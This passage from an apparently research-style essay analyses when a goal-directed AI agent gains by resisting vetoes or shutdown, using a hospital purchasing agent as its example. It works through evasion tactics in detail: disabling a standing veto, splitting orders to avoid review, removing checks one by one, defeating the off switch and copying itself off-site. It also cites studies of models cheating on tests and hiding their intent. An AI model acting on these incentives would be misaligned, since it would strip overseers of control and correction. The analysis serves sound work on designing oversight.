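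This correction removes the agent's reason to avoid her, but it also makes the off switch useless for correcting single orders once the agent's later work is worth more than 20. She then has to let the hospital buy syringes it can't use, because shutting the agent down, her only way to stop the order, would lose more value than the order does. A cancel button is worth 4 to both of them in that situation.

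A manager might still have good reason to switch the agent off. In these calculations, *V* should be the value of the later work given that the order was bad. If one bad order shows that the agent misreads every contract, its later work may be worth only 5, and an agent that shares her goal would agree that it should stop. But if the later work is worth 50 by the agent's goal and 5 by hers, she will switch the agent off after a bad order, and the agent does better not to ask. This disagreement doesn't matter if she only cancels the order.

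The hospital can also replace the agent. If the new agent recovers 70% of the value of the remaining work, shutdown loses only 15 of the 50, which is less than the 20 lost to a bad order. The agent then does best to ask, even if the manager shuts it down over every bad order. This holds as long as the replacement recovers more than 60% of the value. It also requires a goal that somebody else can fulfil, a kind of goal that Clark leaves out of the argument for resisting intervention. If the agent's goal is well-stocked store rooms, a competent successor can achieve it. A successor doesn't help if the agent's goal is to collect reward itself, or if the successor will pursue a different goal.

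### How many goals does each restriction hurt?

The losses so far belong to one agent with one known goal. The power-seeking theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* cover a whole range of possible goals. The paper measures an agent's ability to achieve them with a quantity named POWER:

POWER = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best value obtainable from the state − reward for the state itself)

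The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting the reward for the current state leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent in the off state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can move freely between two states, or stay in either, has a POWER of 2/3. These are the average values of one random number and of the larger of two, so they follow the n/(n + 1) pattern again. The off state scores 1/2 because the theorems give it a random reward like any other state, whereas the earlier calculation fixed its reward at 0. The loss from shutdown is therefore smaller. With ten options, it is 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, while the loss from a veto of the best option is still 0.09. The agent then loses about a fifth as much from a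 veto as from shutdown, instead of a tenth.

One corollary in the paper concerns states in which an agent can remain for ever. If an agent maximises its average reward over time and can choose among several such states, then for any one of them, it does best to end up elsewhere under most shuffles of the rewards. This applies to every such state, including the off state. If an agent wouldn't pursue a particular outcome under most goals anyway, it loses nothing under those goals when that outcome is banned.

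Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example from the video game Pac-Man. The player's character can end up dead, with an apple or with a cherry. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible goals. Death is the best outcome for two of them and a piece of fruit is best for the other four. The same six goals can be used to compare three restrictions:

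| Restriction | Goals it hurts | Average loss over all six |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on the cherry | 2 | 1.7 |
| A veto on whichever outcome the character chooses | 6 | 5 |
| Certain death | 4 | 5 |

With *n* equally accessible outcomes instead of three, a ban on one fixed outcome leaves the agent worse off under about 1/*n* of its possible goals. Shutdown leaves only one outcome, so the agent is worse off under all but about 1/*n* of them. A veto on whatever the agent chooses leaves it worse off under every goal that has a single best outcome, though the loss shrinks as close substitutes become more common.

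The manager's cancel button works in this last way, because she cancels orders that the agent has proposed. A standing rule against buying from one supplier is closer to a fixed ban. One kind of fallback hurts as many goals as shutdown does. If the manager replaces the agent's choice with her own, and her choice settles everything that follows, the agent is left with a single outcome even though it is still running.

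Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that choose perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to any decision procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning that changing an adjustable setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to the first set has *n* distinct counterparts that lead to the second, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has five possible first moves. For an agent that takes the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other moves as favour going down. A ban on going down therefore hurts the agent under at most one setting in five. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that goes down whatever its setting, because that procedure isn't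 retargetable.

### Objections to counting goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and concludes that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival. Gallow does find a bias towards choices that leave the agent more choices later, but these needn't promote its survival. For instance, it might gain many later choices from a gamble that could also destroy it.

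Shutdown can hurt nearly all goals even if any particular plan for carrying on has only even odds of beating being off. Suppose an agent has ten possible plans for carrying on and one in which it is off, and all eleven have random values. Each plan for carrying on beats being off half the time, but the best of the ten beats it ten times out of eleven. Shutdown takes away all ten, so the agent's loss should be measured by comparing being off with the best of them. The agent loses something from a veto on a single plan only if that plan was the best.

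Gallow also separates what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become one, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. The loss formulas likewise give the value of escaping a veto or a shutdown without subtracting the effort and risk of escaping. A modest risk might outweigh the 7 that the purchasing agent loses from a cancelled order but not the 60 it loses from shutdown.

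Thorstad objects to treating shuffled goals as goals that an agent could easily have had. On the most natural reading of the theorems, an agent that is content to be shut down is lucky, since most shuffles of its values would have made it want to stay on. Thorstad's counterexample is a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and who could not easily have had those two values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the available crimes produces many more shuffles that favour crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Even imperfect training similarly makes some values much more likely than others.

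This is a strong objection to reading the counts as probabilities, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concedes that some shuffles may be more likely than others. The objection also applies to vetoes. A manager usually bans a supplier because the agent keeps ordering from it, so such a ban would hurt the agent far more often than one time in *n*.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to both critics with an argument that relies less on counting. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability for each possible final outcome. One position can be more powerful than another in two ways that matter here:

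- **Inclusion:** it offers every lottery that the other position offers, and some more. The extra lotteries help some goals and harm none.
- **Interiority:** the other position's lotteries all lie strictly inside its own set, so that from any of them the agent could shift the probabilities a little in every direction. This helps every goal except complete indifference, because the agent can always make a better outcome slightly more likely.

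After an agent is destroyed, it has only one lottery left, the one that results from its doing nothing. Tarsney points out that it could normally have obtained the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, and could usually have improved on it in any direction. Survival is therefore typically better by interiority, and an agent with nearly any goal loses by being destroyed. A ban on one fixed option removes some lotteries and leaves the others, so the agent's position before the ban was better only by inclusion. The agent loses nothing if the best lottery for its goal is still available. A veto on whatever the agent chooses fits neither description, because the lotteries it removes depend on the agent's goal.

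The argument about survival largely avoids Thorstad's objection, since it applies to the values an agent actually has, not to shuffled versions of them. But it assumes that being off and doing nothing lead to the same outcome. An agent that wants to be off for its own sake, like the one in Thorstad's example that gives shutdown the highest reward, violates that assumption. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

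We also can't predict what an agent will choose in every situation from power alone. Tarsney contrasts hard-to-please agents, which find most outcomes nearly worthless and want the power to secure a few excellent ones, with easy-to-please agents, which find most outcomes nearly ideal and want the power to avoid a few terrible ones. This difference also affects how much they lose from a veto. An agent with only one outcome worth having can lose as much from a single veto as from shutdown. An agent that is happy with almost anything loses very little from a veto, unless the fallback is one of the few outcomes it can't stand.

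## When do many small vetoes give a large reason to resist?

The purchasing agent usually loses little from one veto, but if it changes the setting that sends orders to the manager's screen, it avoids all the losses her future vetoes would have caused. That gain can be calculated for a settled agent, which sees no corrective value in her vetoes.

### Adding up the losses

Let *v* be the chance that the manager vetoes the agent's action at any one step, and let *ℓ* be the agent's loss each time she does. The expected loss at each step is v × ℓ. If a veto at one step has no effect on later steps, and the agent discounts later losses by γ per step, the standing veto costs it

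vℓ + γvℓ + γ²vℓ + … = vℓ / (1 − γ)

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.99. The manager vetoes 10% of its actions, and each veto reduces its reward by 0.5. The agent expects to lose 0.05 per step, or a discounted total of 0.05/0.01 = 5, which is ten times the loss from a single veto. Without vetoes, its expected discounted reward would be 1/0.01 = 100, so the manager's ongoing vetoes reduce it by 5%.

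*The Oversight Game* extends the off-switch game to many steps and lets the human either replace an action or switch the system off for good. If each replacement loses at most ε compared with the system's original policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is the sum above with a veto at every step. According to the paper, this limit doesn't apply to shutdown unless being off is nearly as good as carrying on.

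The loss from shutdown needs a different calculation, because shutdown happens only once. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns *r* per step and faces a fixed probability *p* of permanent shutdown at each step. The agent is still running after *t* steps with probability (1 − p)^t, so its position is worth

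r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

In this formula, the risk of shutdown works like a lower discount factor. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 0.1% chance of shutdown per step, the value of the agent's position is about 91 instead of 100. The manager would have to veto about 18% of the agent's actions to reduce the value by the same amount.

This comparison depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks:

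| Discount factor | Value with no intervention | Cost of a 10% veto rate | Cost of a 0.1% shutdown risk | Veto rate that costs as much as the shutdown risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | almost 100% |

The vetoes reduce the agent's value by 5% in every row. The shutdown risk reduces it by 0.1% in the first row and by half in the last, because much of a far-sighted agent's value comes from rewards hundreds of steps ahead, when it may have been shut down. With these numbers, an agent gains more from removing the vetoes if its discount factor is below about 0.98, and more from removing the shutdown risk if it is above that.

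### Evading one veto or removing them all

Suppose any act of resistance loses the agent 2 units of value. When the manager is about to veto an order, evading the veto gains the agent only 0.5, so evading vetoes one at a time is never worthwhile, however many there are. But disabling the standing veto takes a single act of resistance and gains the agent 5. An agent could therefore accept every individual veto for years and still have a good reason to disable the standing veto.

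With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent loses only 0.1 in total to the standing veto, so neither kind of resistance is worthwhile. Disabling the veto becomes worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.975. The agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 2 steps at 0.5, 40 at 0.975 and 100 at 0.99. The same threshold applies to an agent that doesn't discount but knows when its work will end. It loses 0.05 per step to the veto, so it needs more than 40 remaining steps to recover the 2 it loses by disabling the veto.

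Clark says that an agent with a short enough planning horizon never takes the veto into account, and suggests that this may describe today's heavily discounted policies. "Never" is slightly too strong, since even the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would gain 0.1 if it could disable the veto without effort or delay. The length of a step also matters, because an agent that submits more actions per day has more reason to disable the veto, even if it is no more patient. If an agent discounts by 0.99 per day and submits ten orders a day instead of one, each with an expected loss of 0.05, its total discounted loss from the standing veto is 50 instead of 5.

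Saklakov also counts the time that resistance takes. In that model, an agent that removes human control always succeeds, but it loses one step's reward and takes a one-off penalty. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk per step would accept a penalty of up to 48.75 steps' worth of reward, and one with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk would accept up to about 3.7. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk wouldn't resist even with no penalty, because it would rather have the current step's reward. If disabling the standing veto also takes up a step, the largest penalty that the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would accept falls from 5 steps' worth of reward to 4. The agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would again not resist even with no penalty.

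*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or make it less likely that someone presses it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, then under the theorem's conditions it reliably acts to prevent pressing. Even a weak preference is enough, so the same reasoning would apply to a button that cancels a glove order. The size of the loss matters when the agent has to give something up to prevent pressing. Clark cites another of Thornley's results, in which a more patient agent is willing to give up more to influence the button.

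Suppose the veto doesn't stay disabled for good, because at each step the manager notices the change and restores the setting with probability *s*. Disabling the veto is then worth vℓ/(1 − γ(1 − s)). If *s* is 2%, the gain falls from 5 to about 1.7, which is less than the 2 the agent loses by tampering. The hospital could therefore make this tampering a net loss for the agent by checking the setting at random about once every fifty orders, even if it never punished the agent. If the agent lost only 0.5 by tampering, the hospital would need to check about once every eleven orders.

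### When one veto changes the price of the next

The simple sum fails when a veto at one step changes what the agent can lose at another. Suppose the hospital wants to replace all its infusion pumps, and the agent has a 20-step plan that is worth 100 when finished and nothing before then. The manager has a 5% chance of vetoing each step, and any veto ends the plan. The plan survives with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the standing veto costs the agent 64. If the same 100 came from 20 separate orders worth 5 each, it would cost the agent only 5. (These figures leave out discounting.)

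The loss is this large because each veto is final. If the agent could propose a vetoed step again at the next opportunity, with the same 5% chance of refusal, it would finish only about one step late on average.

The agent's reason to resist also depends on whether the vetoes are independent. If the manager has a 5% chance of objecting to the whole project and otherwise approves every step, the agent expects to lose only 5. She could make that decision once, at the start. An agent that needs one approval for a plan has much less reason to resist than an agent that needs twenty, but a manager who approves only once can't stop the plan if something goes wrong halfway through.

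Vetoes interact differently when the agent has alternatives. Suppose two suppliers could provide the pumps equally well. The agent loses nothing if the manager blocks one of them, but it loses the full 100 if she blocks both. With an independent 5% chance of each veto, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.25, so resisting isn't worthwhile if it lowers the agent's payoff by 2. Once the manager has blocked the first supplier, the expected loss rises to 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the same effort becomes worthwhile. An agent that accepted the first veto may therefore resist the second, even though the two look the same to an observer.

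Her reason for the first veto affects this calculation. If she blocked the first supplier because its pumps' plugs don't fit the hospital's sockets, and the second supplier's pumps have the same plugs, she will almost certainly block the second too. The agent then has as much to lose as if there had been only one supplier.

The proof in *The Oversight Game* adds up losses using a general rule that works in both examples. The rule counts each veto as the amount the agent would lose, in the situation where the veto happens, if no more vetoes followed. The veto on the first supplier then counts as 0 and the veto on the second as 100. In the 20-step plan every veto counts as 100, but a later veto can happen only if the plan has survived until then, so the expected total is 64 instead of 20 × 5 = 100.

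### Proposing what the manager will accept

An agent can also reduce its losses by proposing actions that the manager will approve. Suppose the earlier agent, which earns 1 per step, can predict which 10% of its proposals she would veto. If it can replace each of these with an acceptable alternative worth 0.9, it loses 0.1 each time instead of 0.5, for a total loss of 1. It would lose 2 by disabling the veto, so it does better to leave the veto in place. But if the best acceptable alternative is worth only 0.6, the total loss is 4, and the agent still gains by disabling the veto, even though the manager never has to use it.

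Learning what she will veto can lower the total in the same way. If the alternatives she accepts are nearly as good and the chance of a veto falls by 2% of its current level at each step, the total drops from 5 to about 1.7.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents had reason to disable a supervisor even if they obeyed it. An agent earns a reward for its own task and another for bringing water to people who ask. If it is about to neglect a request, a supervisor intervenes. The agent can also use a step to disable the supervisor permanently. In one version, an intervention ends the agent's run, and it earns nothing more. In the other, the supervisor brings the water itself and the agent carries on.

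For the first version, Balogh derived how large the reward for bringing water must be, as a share of the reward for the agent's own task, for the agent to leave the supervisor alone:

γ³q / (1 − γ + γq)

Here *q* is the chance that a request arrives at each step. With a discount factor of 0.95 and *q* = 0.5, the share is about 82%. At a discount factor of 0.5, it is only about 8%, so a short-sighted agent needs far less reward to tolerate supervision.

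In the simulation, the reward for water was 3, which was 50% of the reward of 6 for the agent's own task. Agents in all five training runs frequently disabled the supervisor when an intervention ended the run, but almost never when the supervisor did the work instead. In Balogh's calculation, an agent below the threshold doesn't neglect requests while the supervisor is active, so the supervisor doesn't intervene. The agent disables the supervisor because meeting the requests takes time from its higher-reward task.

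The second version resembles a veto with a generous fallback, so it supports the view that agents have less reason to resist vetoes than shutdown. The support is weak because the supervisor did the agent's work for it. Balogh reports that these agents didn't learn to bring the water themselves.

How much an agent has to give up to avoid vetoes also depends on how well it bargains. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, study a proposer who makes a series of offers to someone with a veto, without knowing which outcome that person prefers. When both sides are patient, the game can have several equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. In some, the proposer loses most of its bargaining power because the other side's preferences are private. In others, which exist only under certain conditions, the proposer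 does as well as if it could commit to all its offers in advance, by first making an offer that only people with little to gain from a deal accept and then demanding more from the rest.

A purchasing agent that bargained like this could get much of what it wanted while leaving the veto in place. It would have less reason to disable the veto, but the veto would also protect the manager less.

### Does the incentive fade as vetoes become rarer?

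Clark argues that the incentive to weaken a veto limits itself. In Clark's calculation, an attempt that succeeds with probability *q* and recovers an amount Δ of the agent's loss is worth q × Δ. From this Clark subtracts the cost of the attempt, *c*, and the expected loss from any intervention it provokes. The agent can't recover more than its whole remaining loss, *d*. So no attempt pays once

d < c / q

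With a discount factor of 0.99 and a loss of half a step's reward per veto, *d* is 50 times the veto rate. If an attempt to resist uses up two steps' reward and is sure to work, it stops being worthwhile when the veto rate falls below 4%. If it works only half the time, the threshold is 8%. Each success leaves less reward to recover, but the next attempt uses up just as much, so an agent that gradually talks the manager into checking fewer orders should eventually stop. Clark presents this as a limit on when resisting is worthwhile in any single round and doesn't claim to model repeated play.

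The limit doesn't protect a veto that the agent can disable in one go, because the agent can then take the veto rate from 10% to zero without stopping at 4%. Where the agent has to work gradually, the veto rate at which it stops depends on how the losses interact. Suppose again that an attempt costs 2 and is sure to work:

| What the agent is trying to do | Cost of a 5% veto rate | Veto rate below which no attempt pays |
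|---|---|---|
| Complete 20 separate orders, each worth 5 | 5 | 2% |
| Complete a 20-step plan worth 100, which any veto ends | 64 | 0.1% |
| Use either of two suppliers for a purchase worth 100 | 0.25 | 14% |

Clark's inequality holds in all three cases because no attempt can recover more than the whole loss. But it gives the manager little reassurance in the 20-step plan, since the agent may have reason to keep resisting until she vetoes only one step in a thousand. With two suppliers, it is more reassuring than Clark's argument suggests, because halving the veto rate cuts the loss to a quarter.

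Clark also says that the incentive is weakest where the agent has already had the most success. That can be false if the agent removes checks one at a time. Suppose exempting a step of the 20-step plan from approval is worthwhile to the agent only if it raises the plan's chance of survival by more than 3 percentage points. With all 20 checks in place, exempting one step raises that chance from 35.8% to 37.7%, a gain of 1.9 points. With one check left, exempting that step raises it from 95% to 100%, a gain of 5 points. The total at stake has fallen from 64 points to 5, which is consistent with Clark's argument, but the gain from the next exemption has more than doubled.

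An agent that considered removing one check at a time would leave all 20 in place, because removing the first would gain it 1.9 and lose it 3. If it faced ten checks or fewer, it would remove them all, one after another. An agent that planned ahead would remove all 20 from the start, because in total it would gain 64 and lose 60.

Clark again assumes that the average loss per intervention is fixed, but acknowledges that the effect weakens if that loss rises as interventions become rarer. The loss does rise in the 20-step plan, because when there are fewer checks elsewhere, each veto is more likely to stop a plan that would otherwise have succeeded.

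Clark concludes that weakening the veto isn't worth the effort or risk for a well-behaved agent, because people have little reason to intervene against it and it therefore loses almost nothing to the veto. This is convincing if the agent prefers orders the manager would approve anyway, but less so if it behaves well only because of the veto. Clark's *d* counts the loss from interventions but leaves out what the agent gives up to avoid them. In Balogh's calculation, that sacrifice is the agent's only reason to disable the supervisor.

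### The repeated game

These calculations assume the manager's veto rate is fixed. In practice she would probably veto more orders after catching the agent trying to bypass her, and a capable agent would expect this. Clark describes the real problem as a repeated game against a strategic opponent, which is "as far as we know, unanalyzed". Clark notes that Wängberg and colleagues made the human a strategic player, but their game has only one round. Garber and colleagues left sequences of decisions to later work, noting that these may give the agent new reasons to avoid shutdown.

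Other papers cover further parts of the problem, and most of them appeared before Clark's, which is dated August 2026:

- *The Oversight Game* has many steps and a permanent off state. Its main results concern players whose interests largely coincide, and the agent can skip approval for one action at a time but can't disable the human's power to override it.
- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends a one-round off-switch game to several steps by choosing the agent's utilities so that it accepts correction. It therefore doesn't tell us what an agent with other goals would do.
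- Tong gives a partial analysis of repeated rounds in which the human and the agent share a reward and learn from each other's earlier choices. An action in one round has no lasting physical effects on the next, and Tong names the version with such effects as the main open problem.
- Saklakov allows the humans to anticipate resistance, but they choose only once, between trusting the agent and shutting it down first. Saklakov concludes that peaceful coexistence is stable only if the agent would lose by resisting.
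- Balogh's paper, from November 2026, lets the agent disable its supervisor for good, but the supervisor follows a fixed rule and doesn't respond to the threat.

None of them combines a human who adapts, an agent with its own goals and a way to disable the veto permanently. Until someone analyses a game with all three, the sums in this section can show how much an agent has at stake at a given veto rate, but not what rate the manager and the agent would settle on. They might never settle on one. If the manager became suspicious and doubled her veto rate from 10% to 20%, the agent's gain from disabling the veto would double from 5 to 10, which would give her more reason to be suspicious.

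## Does the threat of shutdown deter an agent from resisting a veto?

A veto has to be enforceable. If the manager cancels an order and the purchasing agent places it anyway, she needs a stronger measure, usually switching the agent off or having it retrained. An agent considering whether to resist a veto therefore has to take into account the shutdown that may follow, so its reasons to resist a veto can't be worked out separately from its reasons to resist shutdown.

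### What a settled agent weighs

Clark gives a formula for what an agent gains by resisting, compared with complying:

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

As before, *q* is the probability that the attempt succeeds, Δ is the loss it recovers, *c* is its cost and *d* is the agent's expected loss if it complies. The last term is the penalty, where *p* is the probability that the attempt provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, and *d′* is the agent's expected loss in that case. *q* and *p* can add up to less than 1 because an attempt can also fail without anyone noticing.

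Take the agent that would earn a discounted total of 100 without vetoes and loses 5 of it to the standing veto. Disabling the veto costs it 2 and works nine times in ten. Otherwise the manager notices and shuts the agent down, so it loses all 100. Then

R = 0.9 × 5 − 2 − 0.1 × (100 − 5) = −7

and the agent complies. Put another way, complying is worth 95 and the attempt is worth 0.9 × 100 − 2 = 88.

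With no penalty, the agent would gain 2.5 from the attempt. If the manager reacted only by doubling her veto rate, the agent's loss would rise from 5 to 10, but it would still gain 2. Any response that raises its loss above 30 would deter it, such as suspending it for 31 steps and then letting it carry on under the veto, so she doesn't need a permanent shutdown. A suspension is a series of vetoes, so she can use vetoes to deter resistance to other vetoes, provided the agent can't evade the suspension as well.

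The formula counts every intervention as a loss, which is correct only for a settled agent. Clark distinguishes two kinds of corrective value that such an agent rules out. An intervention has informational value if it teaches the agent something that changes what it does, and causal value if it stops a mistake the agent would otherwise make. Either kind can give an agent a reason not to resist, even without a threat.

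Suppose she catches three mistakes in every hundred orders, each worth one step's reward. Her corrections are worth 3 in total, so the agent would recover only 2 by disabling the veto. Its net gain would be 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, so it leaves the veto alone even without a threat. A settled agent that makes the same mistakes doesn't count the corrections, so without a threat it would disable the veto and achieve less of its own goal. Clark describes this as overconfidence.

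### Are vetoes safe because so little is at stake?

An agent loses little from one veto, which might suggest that it will never risk shutdown to avoid vetoes. Whether that is true depends on the total. If an attempt either removes the veto entirely or ends in shutdown, Clark's formula simplifies, and the agent resists only when

d > c + pX

where *X* is everything it would earn without vetoes. In the example, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12. The agent loses 5 at a veto rate of 10%, so it reaches that limit at 24%. A manager who doubles her veto rate from 10% to 20% is still within the limit. If she triples it to 30%, the agent does better to risk shutdown, even though each veto loses it no more than before. Low stakes therefore make vetoes safe only while the agent loses less by obeying than by risking the penalty.

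Without the threat of shutdown, a more far-sighted agent always has more reason to disable the veto, but under the threat it also has more to lose. At a veto rate of 10%, the agent gives up 5% of its reward by complying but runs a 10% risk of losing everything by resisting, so it complies at any discount factor. At a veto rate of 30%, it gives up 15% of its reward by complying, and resisting becomes worthwhile at discount factors above 0.975.

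### Where the threat fails

The threat of shutdown does little to deter an agent that is nearly sure it can disable the veto without getting caught. If the veto still lowers its payoff by 5, the agent disables it when the chance of getting caught is below 3%. The manager can't make up for this with a harsher penalty, since shutdown already takes everything from the agent. Clark concludes that harsher penalties don't deter an agent that is confident of success, so people have to make success less likely.

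The manager also needs an off switch that works. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that AI differs from ordinary engineered systems because it can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. If the purchasing agent expects to defeat three out of four shutdowns, the expected penalty falls from 9.5 to about 2.4, and disabling the veto becomes slightly worthwhile. The switch does not deter an agent that has already copied itself to computers outside the hospital. Clark suggests that the only deterrents then left are the chance that someone detects the copying and the expense of running without human support.

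An agent could also disable the switch before the veto, but Clark's one-round formula can't represent that sequence. If the manager uses the switch only to punish evasion, an agent that complies loses nothing to it. Disabling the switch is then worth at most 2.5 to the agent, the amount it would gain by removing the veto unpunished. Backing a veto with shutdown therefore gives the agent little extra reason to attack the switch, as long as the manager never shuts down an agent that has done nothing wrong.

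If she does make that mistake, the threat also deters less. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) explains that, among humans, punishing innocent people reduces what a person gains by obeying the law. Suppose an agent that disables the veto has a 10% total chance of being shut down. If an agent that complies has more than about a 7% chance of being shut down by mistake, it does better to disable the veto.

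Finally, the threat of shutdown may not deter an agent that has little left to lose. Suppose that getting one order past the manager is worth 5 and takes no effort, and that she again catches the agent one time in ten and shuts it down. The agent's expected gain from resisting is 4.5. With 100 more orders to place, each worth 0.95, its expected loss is 9.5, so it obeys. With 40 orders left, its expected loss is only 3.8, so it resists. If the hospital plans to replace the agent, the threat weakens as that date approaches, because fewer orders remain.

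### One penalty for every evasion

The manager might shut the agent down for any evasion, however small. This policy would not deter the agent from choosing a large evasion over a small one. The economist George Stigler, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published 1970), explains that a penalty deters someone from a worse offence only if it is heavier than the penalty for a lesser one, an effect he calls marginal deterrence. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, "he had just as well take $5,000".

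Suppose the agent has already split one large order to keep it off the manager's screen. There is a one in ten chance of an audit that would reveal the split, and the same audit would reveal a disabled veto. The agent's position is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 if it stops at the split order, and 0.9 × 100 − 2 = 88 if it also disables the veto. The penalty no longer deters the agent, because disabling the veto now gains it 2.5, whereas before the split it would have lost 7.

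Polinsky and Shavell point out that raising the chance of detecting worse offences has the same effect as raising the penalty for them. If a separate check had a one in ten chance of revealing a disabled veto, going further would be worth only 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 2 = 79, and the agent would stop at the split order. The manager could instead punish a split order with an eleven-step suspension, which would lose the agent about 10. Stopping there would be worth 94, compared with 88 for going further.

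Polinsky and Shavell also point out that the lighter penalty may be too weak to deter the lesser offence. With a one in ten chance of an audit, the agent's expected loss from the suspension is 1, which deters it from splitting an order to gain 0.5 but not from splitting one to gain 3. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, go further, concluding that some very minor offences should be legal. For instance, the hospital might let the agent propose a cancelled glove order again instead of treating this as evasion.

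Retraining is harder to place on such a scale. If it only teaches the agent to read contracts correctly, the agent keeps its goal and loses little. If it replaces the goal, the agent may lose as much as it would from shutdown, judged by the old goal. Clark leaves open whether the argument applies to a system in continual retraining, where each change resembles succession more than interference. Retraining may also change how an agent evades without stopping it from doing so. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares agents with human offenders in this respect and cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which models penalised for "bad thoughts" learned to hide their intent and went on misbehaving.

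### Confronting a human who can only veto

Saklakov's model also shows how patient an agent must be to confront humans by removing their control. In the model, removing control always works, but it takes one step and carries a one-off penalty. The agent's goal gives no weight to the humans' interests, and *k* here is the fixed chance of permanent shutdown at each step.

Saklakov shows that if the one-off cost is zero, the agent confronts when its discount factor is above (1 − √k)/(1 − k), which equals 1/(1 + √k). Now suppose the humans can only veto, and do so as often as they would have shut the agent down. If each veto takes away a fraction ℓ of that step's reward, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(1 + kℓ).

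| Chance of intervention per step | Threshold under shutdown | Threshold if a veto takes the whole step's reward | Threshold if a veto takes half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| 1% | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.760 | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| 50% | 0.586 | 0.667 | 0.800 |

The discount factor above which an agent would confront the human is always higher for a veto than for shutdown, so only a more far-sighted agent would confront a human who can't shut it down. The agent would also give up less reward to escape vetoes. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% risk of shutdown, but nothing to escape vetoes at the same rate.

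Confrontation always succeeds in this model, so the model can't show whether the threat of being shut down after a failed attempt would deter the agent. Suppose instead that confrontation can fail, that failure ends in shutdown, that the one-off cost is zero, and that the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that faces a 1% risk of shutdown at every step would then confront the humans even with a 49% chance of failure. An agent that faces only the standing veto, with its loss of 5, would accept a chance of failure of about 4%. The threat of shutdown is therefore a strong deterrent against resisting vetoes but a weak one against resisting shutdown, because an agent that expects humans to shut it down soon has much less to lose.

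How readily people use the switch therefore matters. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which humans who distrust an agent may shut it down before it acts, and the agent, expecting this, has more reason to avoid shutdown. If a manager uses the switch only for proven evasion, the agent would resist only if it were almost sure to succeed. If she starts to use it on suspicion, the agent moves closer to the point where resisting is worthwhile at nearly even odds.

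### Do AI systems respond to threatened penalties?

Current models can work out the basic incentive to resist. Clark told eight models only that an agent has a settled goal, that the goal takes time to achieve, and that humans can override the agent. Six of the models concluded in most of their answers that such an agent has reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. This result doesn't show that the models would act on that reason, or that a penalty would stop them.

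Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing agents. A state rule required them to use certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command with no penalty, ten of the models always obeyed it. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed only 34% of the time, but it returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Five models always obeyed, even with the small fine. A weak penalty can be worse than none, because some agents then treat the fine as the price of breaking the rule. But the company would have paid the fine, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to a threat against themselves.

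Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so the agents could pass every test only by cheating. A notice that a human auditor would review every change cut cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75% and by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%, but made no clear difference to three other models that cheated. A threat of shutdown didn't change the cheating rate, although Ozer and Nti used it to pressure the agents, not as a penalty for cheating. An added instruction to follow the specification, leave the contradictory test failing and report the conflict worked much better than either. The instruction also said that this outcome was acceptable, and none of the seven models cheated in the 280 runs that included it.

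## Does an agent keep deferring as it learns from repeated vetoes?

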